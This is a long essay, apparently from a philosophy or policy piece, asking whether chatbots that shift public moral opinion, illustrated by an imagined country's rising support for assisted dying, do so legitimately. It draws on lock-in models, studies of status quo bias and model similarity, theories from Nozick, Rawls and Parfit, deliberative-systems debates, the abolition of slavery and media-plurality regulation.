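Lock-in is a more serious possibility, in which a society can no longer realistically revise its present values. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could cause this through a feedback loop in which models influence their users and developers train the next models partly on what those users write and prefer. A user who treats the chatbot as an independent adviser may be hearing her own opinion repeated and taking it as further evidence for that opinion.

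Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating an unknown quantity, such as the share of dying patients whose pain no drug can control. In each round, people make their own imperfect measurements and report their overall beliefs to the AI, which pools them and reports the result back. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own.

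A person's confidence reaches the AI with weight λ₁ and returns to each of the N − 1 people with weight λ₂. One round trip therefore multiplies the group's existing confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is 1 or less, new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, confidence from repetition grows ever faster, while new measurements add only a fixed amount each round, so early errors overwhelm later evidence and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the number is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so even modest trust is enough to produce this false certainty.

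Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, so putting a billion users into this formula doesn't show that lock-in is inevitable. If the AI gave the whole population's opinion no more weight than one person's, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the formula would reduce to λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, which is a much stronger assumption than a weight of 0.2.

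The model also leaves out conversations between people, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge independent of users could counteract the loop. The model is even harder to apply to moral questions. Whether a patient may end his life can't be measured, so nobody could show that a society had settled on the wrong answer. But double counting could still make people more confident than their reasons justify and less willing to listen to new arguments.

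Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Each agent repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" whose beliefs came from the group. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows how lock-in might happen, but the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and real people might not follow it as readily.

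Their evidence from real users is mixed. They examined about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with ChatGPT models through another website, and measured the variety of concepts in users' messages. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Variety also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. All six of its measures pointed towards less variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

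Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people bring it a narrower range of questions. The topics people ask about are also a poor measure of their beliefs, since a thousand users could all ask about assisted dying and each hold a different view. The study gives companies a good reason to look for a feedback loop in their own data, but it does not show that one is locking in anyone's values.

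### Should moral progress be easy to undo?

The abolition of slavery seems to be a decisive objection to requiring that a legitimate moral change be easy to reverse. Such a requirement would make abolition look suspect, which is absurd. A country would be worse if slavery might return within five years, and many countries deliberately make basic rights hard to repeal.

This objection has much less force against requiring that people can still challenge the new view. A constitution can make a right very hard to repeal while leaving everyone free to argue against it. That freedom burdens some people, who must listen to others argue that they should have fewer rights. But the requirement doesn't oblige a chatbot to give slavery's defenders equal time. It is hard to decide which questions are still open enough to deserve a balanced answer. The question of slavery is closed, but committed supporters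 and opponents of assisted dying may each think that question is closed in their favor. When a company stops presenting one side of such a question, it makes that side harder to revive.

Keeping the means of revision is easier to defend, because nobody has to decide which questions are closed. Abolitionists needed a press, public meetings and legislatures to win. Those same means could in principle bring slavery back, so someone certain that slavery is wrong might want to give them up to guarantee that it never returns. But a society certain that slavery was right could have given them up to protect slavery, and abolition would then never have happened.

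This requirement may be too easy to satisfy formally. In the imagined country the press is free and any user can get a fair version of the opposing case, but perhaps hardly anyone asks for it. A more revealing test would be whether people still respond to new evidence. Suppose a careful study found that many patients in the neighbouring country had asked to die because relatives pressed them to. If even people who had supported assisted dying for the sake of patients' freedom were unmoved, that would suggest the country was losing its ability to correct itself. In the version where support fell by 12 points, the equivalent evidence would be a study showing that the ban left many patients in pain that no drug could control.

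Some consequences of acting on a moral view are permanent, even if opinion later changes. A country that allows assisted dying and later rejects it cannot bring back the patients who died. Refusing it can also cause permanent harm, because accepting it later does not undo the suffering of patients who were refused. So a society has reason to demand more evidence before acting on a new moral view than before letting people adopt it, and also to count the harm of waiting.

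### When a model holds views still

Ammann argues that blocking a legitimate change in people's values is also wrong. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from learning to love something new would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives, even if it left their present values untouched. A company that keeps its chatbot's defaults close to existing opinion, to avoid changing people's values, could wrong its users in the same way.

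Ammann is especially concerned about what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure and gradually stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Students who care about their grades may pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom, which grades capture badly. AI could make this worse. A recruiter reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. A system that efficiently applies the firm's existing criteria will reject that candidate, so the firm won't learn what it missed. Ammann doesn't claim that measuring values always has this effect, and people can correct for it if they know about the risk.

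Some evidence suggests that chatbots favour existing arrangements. *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, found that chatbots recommended a policy 70% of the time when it was already in place, but only 34% of the time when it was new (University of Waterloo, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, 2026).

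The study's design makes it unlikely that the merits of the policies explain the gap. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 responses from six chatbots. In one example, a chatbot advised against pausing wind turbines during bird migration when this would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, but advised keeping the pause when it was already policy. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, so switching chatbots would probably not have helped much.

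The bias may not extend to every subject, since the researchers found no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating. But *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a similar bias in responses to moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were more likely than people to favour doing nothing. For instance, they tended to recommend against legalising a controversial practice that would benefit public health.

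People have this bias too. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), participants rated a town layout lower when told it was planned than when told it already existed. Some caution about change is sensible, because an existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny, and Wynes accepts that favouring the status quo may be good in areas such as proven medical advice. But a chatbot with a strong enough bias would advise one country to keep its ban on assisted dying and another to keep assisted dying legal, even if patients' needs in the two countries were identical.

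These studies measured what chatbots recommend, and nobody has shown that the bias slows moral change. If it did, pollsters might easily miss it. Suppose an ageing population and a new law in a neighbouring country would have raised support for assisted dying by 12 points on their own, but cautious chatbots held the rise to 6. That effect would be as large as adding 6 points to a rise of 6, but it would produce no sudden shift for anyone to question.

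A company therefore has to justify a default that keeps views where they are, just as it must justify one that moves them. Updating the default whenever public opinion changes would not avoid the problem, because this could create the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe. The company could give more weight to surveys of people who rarely use chatbots, but regular users influence many of those people too.

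## Is it the conversation or the whole social process that is legitimate?

A company might be able to defend every answer its chatbot gave about assisted dying, but not their combined effect. In the imagined country, each user knew she was talking to a machine, got accurate information, and could have asked for the opposing case. If a standard of legitimacy applies to each conversation, the change in public opinion is legitimate as long as every conversation that produced it was acceptable. But the standard could instead apply to the whole process by which a society reached its view, and that process may have faults that no single conversation has.

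### Fair steps and fair results

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about wealth. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick held that if holdings were just at the start and every later transfer was voluntary, the result is just, however unequal. In his best-known example, a million fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick argues that none of the fans can complain, because they all paid willingly.

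Nozick's reasoning can easily be extended to moral views, though he was not writing about them. The 12-point rise would be legitimate if people held their old views legitimately and each conversation treated them properly. One advantage of this standard is that nobody can dismiss a view someone reached by fair means just because too many other people reached it too. Another is that nobody has to say what a fair distribution of moral opinion would look like, which nobody knows.

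Nozick's theory is hard to extend to moral views because it justifies present holdings only if the earlier ones were just, and he accepted that past injustice calls for correction. Many people learned their first moral views from parents or churches that punished doubt. If legitimate views must have a history free of such pressure, the country's old opinions on assisted dying may be no more legitimate than its new ones.

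Rawls thought that a fair start would not be enough, because many separate agreements that each seem fair can gradually undermine the conditions that made them fair. Some families may honestly build up so much wealth that their children have far better schools and more political influence, and other people's children then have to bargain with them on worse terms. He compared the remedy to the professional basketball draft, in which the weakest teams pick new players first. The champions have not cheated, but without such a rule their wins could leave the league with few games worth watching.

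Rawls therefore wanted two sets of rules. Contract law and similar rules govern dealings between individuals, while inheritance taxes and public education keep background conditions fair. If the background rules work, people can buy and sell without calculating how each purchase affects the distribution of wealth.

For moral views, one background condition might be that someone making up her mind will come across people who disagree. Suppose she asks five acquaintances, chosen at random, about assisted dying. The chance that all five support it is about 3% if half the country does, 9% if 62% does, and 33% if 80% does. Each person who comes to support it makes it slightly less likely that the next person will hear an objection, even if every conversation is fair.

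But this happens whenever a majority grows, even when it grows because its arguments are better. It would be absurd to reduce its support for that reason. Rawls's argument supports making sure that people can still find the opposing case and those who believe it.

Rawls did not object to institutions shaping a whole population either. He thought a society's institutions create desires and ambitions as well as satisfying them, and that people would probably never come to see themselves as free and equal citizens if public institutions did not teach them to. So on his view, the complaint against chatbots has to be that they damage the conditions that let people keep judging for themselves, not simply that they influence everyone.

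### Effects too small to notice

The New Statesman retells a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer used to torment one victim by turning up a dial a thousand notches. Now each presses a button that turns up every victim's dial by one notch. The victims end the day in the same agony as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

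Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. In *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew the claim that we must sometimes appeal to what people do together. This need not excuse the torturers, because he had also argued in the book that an effect can be too small to notice and still be a harm. If so, each press of the button is bad because of its own effect.

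Other philosophers disagree about whether Parfit should have given up the original claim. Ben Eggleston argued that it commits Parfit to thinking that merely taking part in something harmful matters morally, which does not fit his other views. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends a version of the claim that gives no weight to mere participation. The dispute would matter if a fourth company launched a chatbot with the same lean as the other three, and all its users would otherwise have used one of those. The fourth company would make no difference to public opinion by itself, but its conversations would belong to a set that together did make a difference.

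A single conversation about assisted dying may have an effect too small to notice, even if many conversations together shift public opinion. Suppose chatbots caused the entire 12-point rise, and each adult had 20 conversations on the subject over the five years. If the effects simply added up, one conversation each would raise support by 0.6 points, a net gain of six supporters per thousand people. With opinion evenly split, an experiment comparing one such conversation with none would need about 109,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

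This case differs from Parfit's in two important ways. His thousand torturers each decide to press a button, whereas a company sets the default for millions of conversations with a single decision, as if it had wired all the buttons together. The effect of that decision is also not small. The puzzle about tiny contributions does apply to a user who repeats a chatbot's argument to her brother, but it does little to excuse the company.

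The other difference is that agony is bad for the victims whatever one's moral outlook, while greater support for assisted dying is a harm only if assisted dying is wrong. Anyone who objects to the total effect without taking sides on assisted dying would have to point to something else that accumulates, such as the public's dependence on a default that nobody has publicly defended.

### When one-sided speech helps

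Judging only the conversations can also be too harsh. Suppose some disabled people fear that legal assisted dying will put pressure on people like them, and newspapers have ignored them for years. They block the entrance to a hospital, present only their own side, and shout down the minister who comes to talk. But the rest of the country may then hear a serious worry for the first time.

In 2012 Jane Mansbridge and seven other political theorists published an essay that set out a way of assessing such cases. *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*, by Owen and Smith, describes it as a manifesto. Mansbridge and her colleagues argue that no single forum, however well designed, can deliberate enough to make most of a democracy's decisions legitimate. In their view, we should therefore also judge the deliberative system, meaning the connected places where a society discusses and settles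 public questions, from parliaments and courts to the media and everyday talk. One part can make up for another's weaknesses. For example, a partisan speech may be unfair to opponents but bring in people whom a politer debate had left out.

They give the system three functions. It should produce opinions and decisions based on facts and good reasons, promote respect among citizens, and include everyone concerned on equal terms. They also describe five faults that can damage it:

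- **Tight coupling:** the parts are so closely connected that they stop correcting one another.
- **Decoupling:** the parts are so far apart that good arguments in one never reach the others.
- **Institutional domination:** one institution controls the rest, as when a ruling party runs the press.
- **Social domination:** one class or interest has too much influence over many of the parts.
- **Entrenched partisanship:** citizens are so divided that they won't listen to the other side.

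Tight coupling is probably the most relevant fault in the imagined country. If doctors, journalists and legislators' staff all consult the same three chatbots, a newspaper may no longer notice what a ministry has overlooked, even if each consultation is fair.

### Who pays for a better debate?

The approach can excuse too much. John Dryzek, another theorist of deliberative systems, argued that the Australian populist Pauline Hanson made her country more deliberative, because her extreme rhetoric brought neglected points of view into the open. Owen and Smith reply that the rhetoric was often racist and aimed at vulnerable groups. Counting it as a gain treats those groups as a means of improving debate for everyone else. A society could even become more respectful overall while treating one minority with greater contempt.

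Changes in values can also differ between groups in ways that a judgment about the whole country would miss. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) gives the example of the contraceptive pill. In the usual story, the pill helped Americans move from valuing chastity to valuing sexual freedom. But in the experience of many Black Americans, the pill, along with forced sterilisation, helped to stigmatise Black fertility. Similarly, chatbots that stressed patients' wishes might lead healthy people to value choice more while making some disabled people feel they were a burden.

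Mansbridge and her colleagues warn that without clear criteria, almost any behaviour can be excused because it seems to contribute to the system somehow, and they want to judge the parts as well as the whole. Owen and Smith think the group's criteria are still too weak to determine when bad behaviour in one part is acceptable. They prefer a principle from Archon Fung, who holds that the worse people's political circumstances are, the further they may depart from the norms of good deliberation. That principle would partly excuse the protesters at the hospital, but it would not excuse a company with hundreds of millions of users.

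Owen and Smith's most troubling objection is that a system could count as deliberative even if citizens hardly deliberated with one another. In a model by Robert Goodin, politicians debate in party meetings, in parliament and in negotiations after an election, while citizens only vote. Another such system might use chatbots. Everyone would discuss assisted dying privately with a chatbot that covers all sides, surveys would report their opinions to parliament, and parliament would debate them well. People would be informed and respectful, and nobody would be left out, but citizens would not have to answer one another.

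Owen and Smith think such a society would lack something important even if it reached the same decisions. People who reason together can discover reasons that none of them had before, and can see themselves as equals making a joint judgment. I think they are right about what is missing, though not every moral question needs a joint judgment.

In *Rethinking the Systemic Turn in Deliberative Democratic Theory*, Hejny and Andersen (2016) point out that theorists have worked out what makes a conversation good but have said much less about how good conversations make a good public debate. The public debate might be no more than the sum of many well-conducted arguments, which would bring back Nozick's answer in another form. Or it might have some rationality of its own, in which case theorists need to explain where that rationality comes from.

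It is also unclear what belongs to the deliberative system. Bevir and Chan (2023), in *What is a deliberative system?*, argue that theorists have never properly defined such a system, so they can't settle where it ends or how to evaluate what happens inside it. Including a woman's conversation with a chatbot about her father would mean applying standards for public debate to a private family decision, but excluding it would leave out the kind of conversation in which many people's views may have changed.

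In *Deliberative ecologies*, Mendonça, Veloso and colleagues would give up the idea of a system altogether. They object that it assigns fixed functions to the places where people talk, as if society were an organism and each place an organ. People and institutions take part in many overlapping relationships, which change them over time. Mendonça and colleagues would map those relationships before asking whether they needed to be more deliberative. This approach suits chatbots, since one person may use the same product as a medical reference, a confidant and a speechwriter within a week. But a standard of legitimacy has to show which relationships are objectionable, and a map alone does not do that.

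### How Britain turned against slavery

The abolition of slavery is a good test case because hardly anyone now doubts the result, yet much of what produced it was not calm argument. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that moral arguments against slavery were available long before they had much effect, because people who benefited from slavery or were used to it were too biased to take them seriously. In her account, change required what she calls contention, in which people press their claims through petitions, boycotts and even revolts as well as arguments. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions, many families gave up sugar grown by enslaved people, and a large revolt in Jamaica shortly before the 1833 abolition law made slavery look much harder to sustain.

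Philip Kitcher's account gives conversation a larger role. As Nickel summarises it, a society makes moral progress when its values become more acceptable to dissenters in an "ideal conversation", where everyone affected takes part, has accurate information and is willing to look for something all of them could live with. Slavery could survive only because its defenders kept enslaved people out of anything resembling that conversation. Kitcher doesn't claim that past progress came about through such conversations. He thinks most of it has been slow and haphazard, and he wants institutions that would make it less so.

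One of Kitcher's examples is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker whose employer asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it but was troubled, and he later spent years visiting Quaker slaveholders to persuade them to free the people they held. Those visits would pass almost any test for a good conversation. A boycott that made a hostess ashamed to serve sugar would do less well on such tests, and a revolt would fail them.

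If every step had to be acceptable, Britain's change of mind about slavery would be at least partly illegitimate. Yet the polite conversations of earlier decades, in which people who profited from slavery assured each other that it was necessary, might meet that standard. This is a strong reason not to judge only the steps.

Judging the whole social process gives a better answer than judging the conversation alone, but it is easy to approve of the abolitionists' pressure only because we approve of abolition. Planters and abolitionists both petitioned Parliament and published pamphlets, but abolitionists also brought the testimony of formerly enslaved people, such as Olaudah Equiano, into a debate that had excluded them. That difference does not depend on the result. A slaveholder would have replied that enslaved people had no right to a say, so counting their inclusion as a mark of legitimacy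 still means taking a side, and on slavery it comes close to taking a side on the main question. The same criterion is much less partisan for assisted dying, since supporters and opponents can agree that dying patients and disabled people should be heard.

A moral revolution may not consist mainly of changed minds. Nickel notes that Nigel Pleasants disputes the usual assumption that it does. If laws and institutions changed first and most people adjusted afterwards, we would learn little about abolition from counting acceptable and unacceptable conversations.

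None of this helps a company that wants to defend a slanted default as a kind of contention. Petitioners and boycotters make their claims openly, so other people can answer them. The companies in the imagined country made no claim, and users can't answer a default they don't know about.

### Making people easier to predict

Ammann argues that a company can illegitimately change a whole population just by trying to predict it. She uses the concept of performative power, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2022 to measure how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithms. A firm with a lot of this power can improve its predictions by changing its users to fit them, whereas a firm with little can only learn more about its users.

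Suppose an AI assistant orders a man's dinner and guesses correctly only 60% of the time because he likes variety. It could improve by studying his tastes more closely or, in Ammann's example, by narrowing them until he always asked for a burger and fries, and then it would almost never be wrong. She worries that the same pressure could simplify people's moral and political values, since predictable users are more profitable.

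Such a change fails her standard of self-determination, because the people who changed took no active part in it and became less able to correct its course. Taking no active part can't be enough to make a change illegitimate, or the office workers who came to value privacy less while working behind glass doors would also have a complaint. The loss of control is a better reason to object, especially when the firm profits from it.

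A reader with expertise in recommender systems objected that most of them just pick whatever a user is most likely to click on next. They don't plan to make her predictable, and clickbait may make her less predictable. If everyone's tastes converge, that may be an accident, like television's effect on how people spent their evenings. Systems that plan many steps ahead are more worrying, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

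Ammann accepted much of this, but replied that whether an influence counts as an accident depends on how much of the process one considers. Each system might optimize only for the next click, while competition between firms favors the systems that make users most profitable. The economy as a whole could then behave as if it were steering people, although no part of it was. This is possible, but showing it for moral values would require evidence that users' values had become simpler and that competition had caused this.

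### Who answers for a result nobody intended?

None of the three companies intended support for assisted dying to rise, which is a good defence against a charge of plotting, but people are also responsible for consequences they could foresee and prevent. Once a company has good reason to think its default is moving opinion, keeping that default is a choice. It also can't easily claim that its share was trivial. If chatbots caused the whole rise and the companies contributed equally, a neutral default at any one of them would have cut the rise from 12 points to 8. Users are in a different position because they could neither see the combined effect nor do much about it.

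Someone may also have a duty to repair a situation without being to blame for it. A basketball league gives the weakest team first pick in the draft without accusing the champions of anything. Under Rawls's division of labour, public institutions are responsible for keeping background conditions fair, and could act without proving that any company had behaved badly.

Rawls meant this division to free ordinary people from having to consider the effects of every transaction. The companies might welcome it, since it seems to excuse them as long as each conversation is honest. But a company whose default reaches much of the adult population is closer to being part of the background, and it can see and change things that its users can't.

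### What one conversation can show

A single conversation could reveal a good deal about whether the imagined country's change was legitimate, but some standards require evidence from across the country.

| Standard | What to check in one conversation | What to check across the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Are the considerations true and relevant? | Do the same ones nearly always come first? |
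| Transparency | Does the user know what is influencing her, and in which direction? | Does the published lean match the answers people get? |
| Reflective endorsement | Does she approve of her new view and how she reached it? | Would approval be just as common if the default had leaned the other way? |
| Consent | Did she agree to this kind of influence? | How many people changed without ever using a chatbot? |
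| Reversibility | Can she stop, or ask for the opposing case? | Can opponents of the new view still get a hearing? |
| Plural sources | Does the chatbot point her to other sources? | How independent are the sources people use? |
| Deliberation | Does the chatbot respond to her objections? | Do citizens answer one another's? |
| Democratic authorization | Nothing useful | Who set the default, and with whose permission? |

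To judge reflective endorsement and consent for one user, we need evidence from her as well as from the transcript. Evidence about the whole country is harder to get, and a company holds much of it.

The two kinds of failure also call for different remedies. If a chatbot lies to a woman about her father's illness, the company has wronged her and owes her a correction, even if the country's public debate is otherwise excellent. If every conversation is honest but nearly everyone gets the same slant, the company may not owe any particular user an apology. Instead, it would have to change the chatbot's default, or others would have to make sure that users also heard from other sources.

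## Does legitimate influence need many independent AI sources?

If nearly everyone in a country gets the same slant from honest chatbots, adding more chatbots might help, provided they don't share the slant. One argument for having many independent sources is that when they agree, that is evidence they are right. Suppose three advisers who have never spoken to one another all tell a woman that her father's wish to die deserves respect. She then has more reason to believe it than if only one had said so. The other argument is that no single source should have the power to move a whole country's opinion unchecked, even if its opinions are good.

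These arguments don't always favour the same remedy. Three companies would divide the power, but they would add little evidence if they trained their chatbots on the same text. Three very different chatbots might add evidence even if one company built them all and kept all the power.

### When agreement counts as evidence

The evidence argument has a mathematical form, the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct, and each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose also that they vote independently, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time.

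Independence also affects how much confidence a unanimous answer justifies. Suppose a user asks three chatbots a question with two possible answers, which she initially considers equally likely, and each chatbot is right 70% of the time. If the chatbots are independent and all agree, she should be 93% confident in their answer. If they are copies, she should be only 70% confident, as if she had asked only one.

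The theorem is hard to apply to moral questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct answer its main metaphysical assumption, and some people deny that there is such an answer about assisted dying. Even if there is one, the advisers must do better than chance. If five advisers each have a 40% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right only 32% of the time, and consulting more such advisers lowers that figure further.

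Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that we can't justify assuming both competence and independence. Roughly, advisers may be right about most questions, but some questions mislead nearly everyone, so advisers' mistakes tend to coincide. If we consider only one question, this source of correlation disappears, but we don't know whether that question is a misleading one.

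### Counting sources that make the same mistakes

A simple formula shows how much correlated errors matter. Averaging n estimates with independent errors divides the variance of the error by n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, averaging reduces the variance only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of its original size. The number of independent sources that would do equally well is therefore

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

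Five models correlated at 0.8 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent sources. A hundred such models would count as just under 1.25, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes the same ceiling for panels of AI judges.

The formula measures how well averaging cancels random errors, so it misses any error that every source always makes. If five chatbots always give patients' wishes too much weight by the same amount, that bias doesn't affect the correlation, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The formula also assumes that the sources are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. r must be the correlation between the sources' errors rather than their answers, since two good doctors may agree mostly because both are right. Nobody can calculate r for assisted dying, because people disagree about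 which answers are errors.

Researchers can calculate how many independent sources a group of models amounts to when a task has a reference answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent sources. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but the expected number would have been fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

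### How alike are the leading models?

The best-known evidence that models resemble one another comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

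These scores are not correlations between errors, so we can't put them into the formula. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) also show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range is therefore about what we would expect from models with different ideas. But pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. They might also be similar, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

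Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people on moral questions in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. They recorded how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The models' profiles were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

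This contrast is probably exaggerated. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so chance affected their profiles much more than the models'. Two models with the same overall profile could also disagree about many particular dilemmas. The average human profile matched the models' almost perfectly, which suggests that the models are close to average opinion but lack the variety found among individuals. That variety matters because someone who asks several friends for advice may hear several different views.

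Models agree less on contested cases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios. All five reached the same verdict on 79, but agreement on the other 21 was close to chance. Those 21 were by definition the scenarios on which at least one model disagreed, which explains some of the contrast. But philosophers also dispute many of them, and assisted dying could easily be that kind of case.

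Other research finds lasting differences between developers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values, and found that model families had systematically different priorities. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Sweden's 2026 election, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took fairly similar positions. GPT was more neutral, and Grok differed on several questions about migration, crime and gender.

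Models that disagree about verdicts can still share a slant in their reasons. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), autonomy made up 22.3% of the values that models mentioned when explaining moral judgments, compared with 5.5% for people. The three chatbots in the imagined country have a similar slant. Whether such agreement is excessive depends on the baseline used for comparison. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that models may agree more than chance predicts because some questions are easy and others are hard.

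The causes are also uncertain, because companies keep most details of their training private. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may share training data or learn from text that other models wrote. The Decoder gives a similar explanation for Grok's results in one test. Elon Musk promotes Grok as "anti-woke", but it still gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Huang and colleagues credit alignment training but did not test this.

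### Few companies, many users

Three companies handle most chatbot use. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares. Here the total is about 0.40, equivalent to a market of 2.5 equally large companies.

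Chatbot use has become less concentrated. ChatGPT's share among chatbot apps fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). This eases the concern about concentrated power, because a change to one company's default now reaches a smaller share of users. It adds evidence only if the models gaining users make different mistakes.

The power argument doesn't depend on there being a correct moral answer, so it is the stronger of the two for assisted dying. Even someone who likes a chatbot's current lean has reason to worry if one company could reverse it overnight for most of the country. But having a few companies instead of one gives limited protection, even if they are independent. If three companies each chose which way to lean by tossing a coin, the chance of all three leaning the same way would be one in four. With ten companies, the chance would be one in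 512.

### What media regulators count

Media law has long dealt with similar worries about newspapers and broadcasters. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2015), Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has two aims for media plurality. People should have diverse viewpoints available and actually consume them, and no one owner or voice should have too much influence over public opinion. Ofcom's *Measuring media plurality* also distinguishes external plurality (variety between companies) from internal plurality (variety within one company).

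Ofcom measures external plurality with a survey figure called the share of reference. Ofcom asks people which news sources they use and how often, then works out each owner's share of the total. When DMGT, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, bought the *i* newspaper, DMGT's share rose only from 3.57% to 3.63%, and Ofcom judged that this did not meaningfully reduce plurality. Ofcom also considered internal plurality and expected the *i* to remain a distinct voice within the group.

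A regulator could ask people where they seek moral advice and calculate the same figure for chatbots. In the imagined country, three companies might each have a third of users, which would look reasonably plural even though the advice from all three leans the same way. So the regulator would also have to compare what the chatbots tell users.

It would then have to decide how much similarity is too much. Ofcom combines numbers with judgment and sets no fixed limit. The Media Reform Coalition, a campaign group, objects that this makes it easier for powerful media companies to influence regulators. It suggests clear thresholds that would trigger safeguards rather than an automatic cap on ownership. One such safeguard is a commitment to internal plurality. That seems a sensible model for chatbots, since a company may gain users by making a better product.

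### Different models, or one model with several outlooks?

External plurality for chatbots would mean several models with openly different outlooks. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, told the university's business school that this could lower the stakes, because no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. But he worried that people would choose an AI that only told them what they already believed.

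Some evidence supports this worry. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots after seeing which news outlets each one used. Of the liberals, 88.8% chose the chatbot with left-leaning sources, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the one with right-leaning sources. Political sorting was weaker with ordinary AI products. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. The gap was 10 percentage points in one task and 20 in another.

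Sorting could also make the models more different. Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new political questions, depending on the model. In a smaller test, drawing both copies' feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement from 32% to 4%. The audiences were deliberately extreme, so these figures don't predict what real products will do. But they show a trade-off, because pooling feedback to keep models from diverging also removes much of the variety among them.

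Sorting matters less if people still listen to a source they would not have chosen. In another experiment by He and colleagues, 412 people had to use both chatbots. Correct fact-checks changed their trust in headlines even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own, though the effect was somewhat smaller for true headlines that favoured the other side. But incorrect fact-checks also changed their trust. A headline is also easier to check than a moral view.

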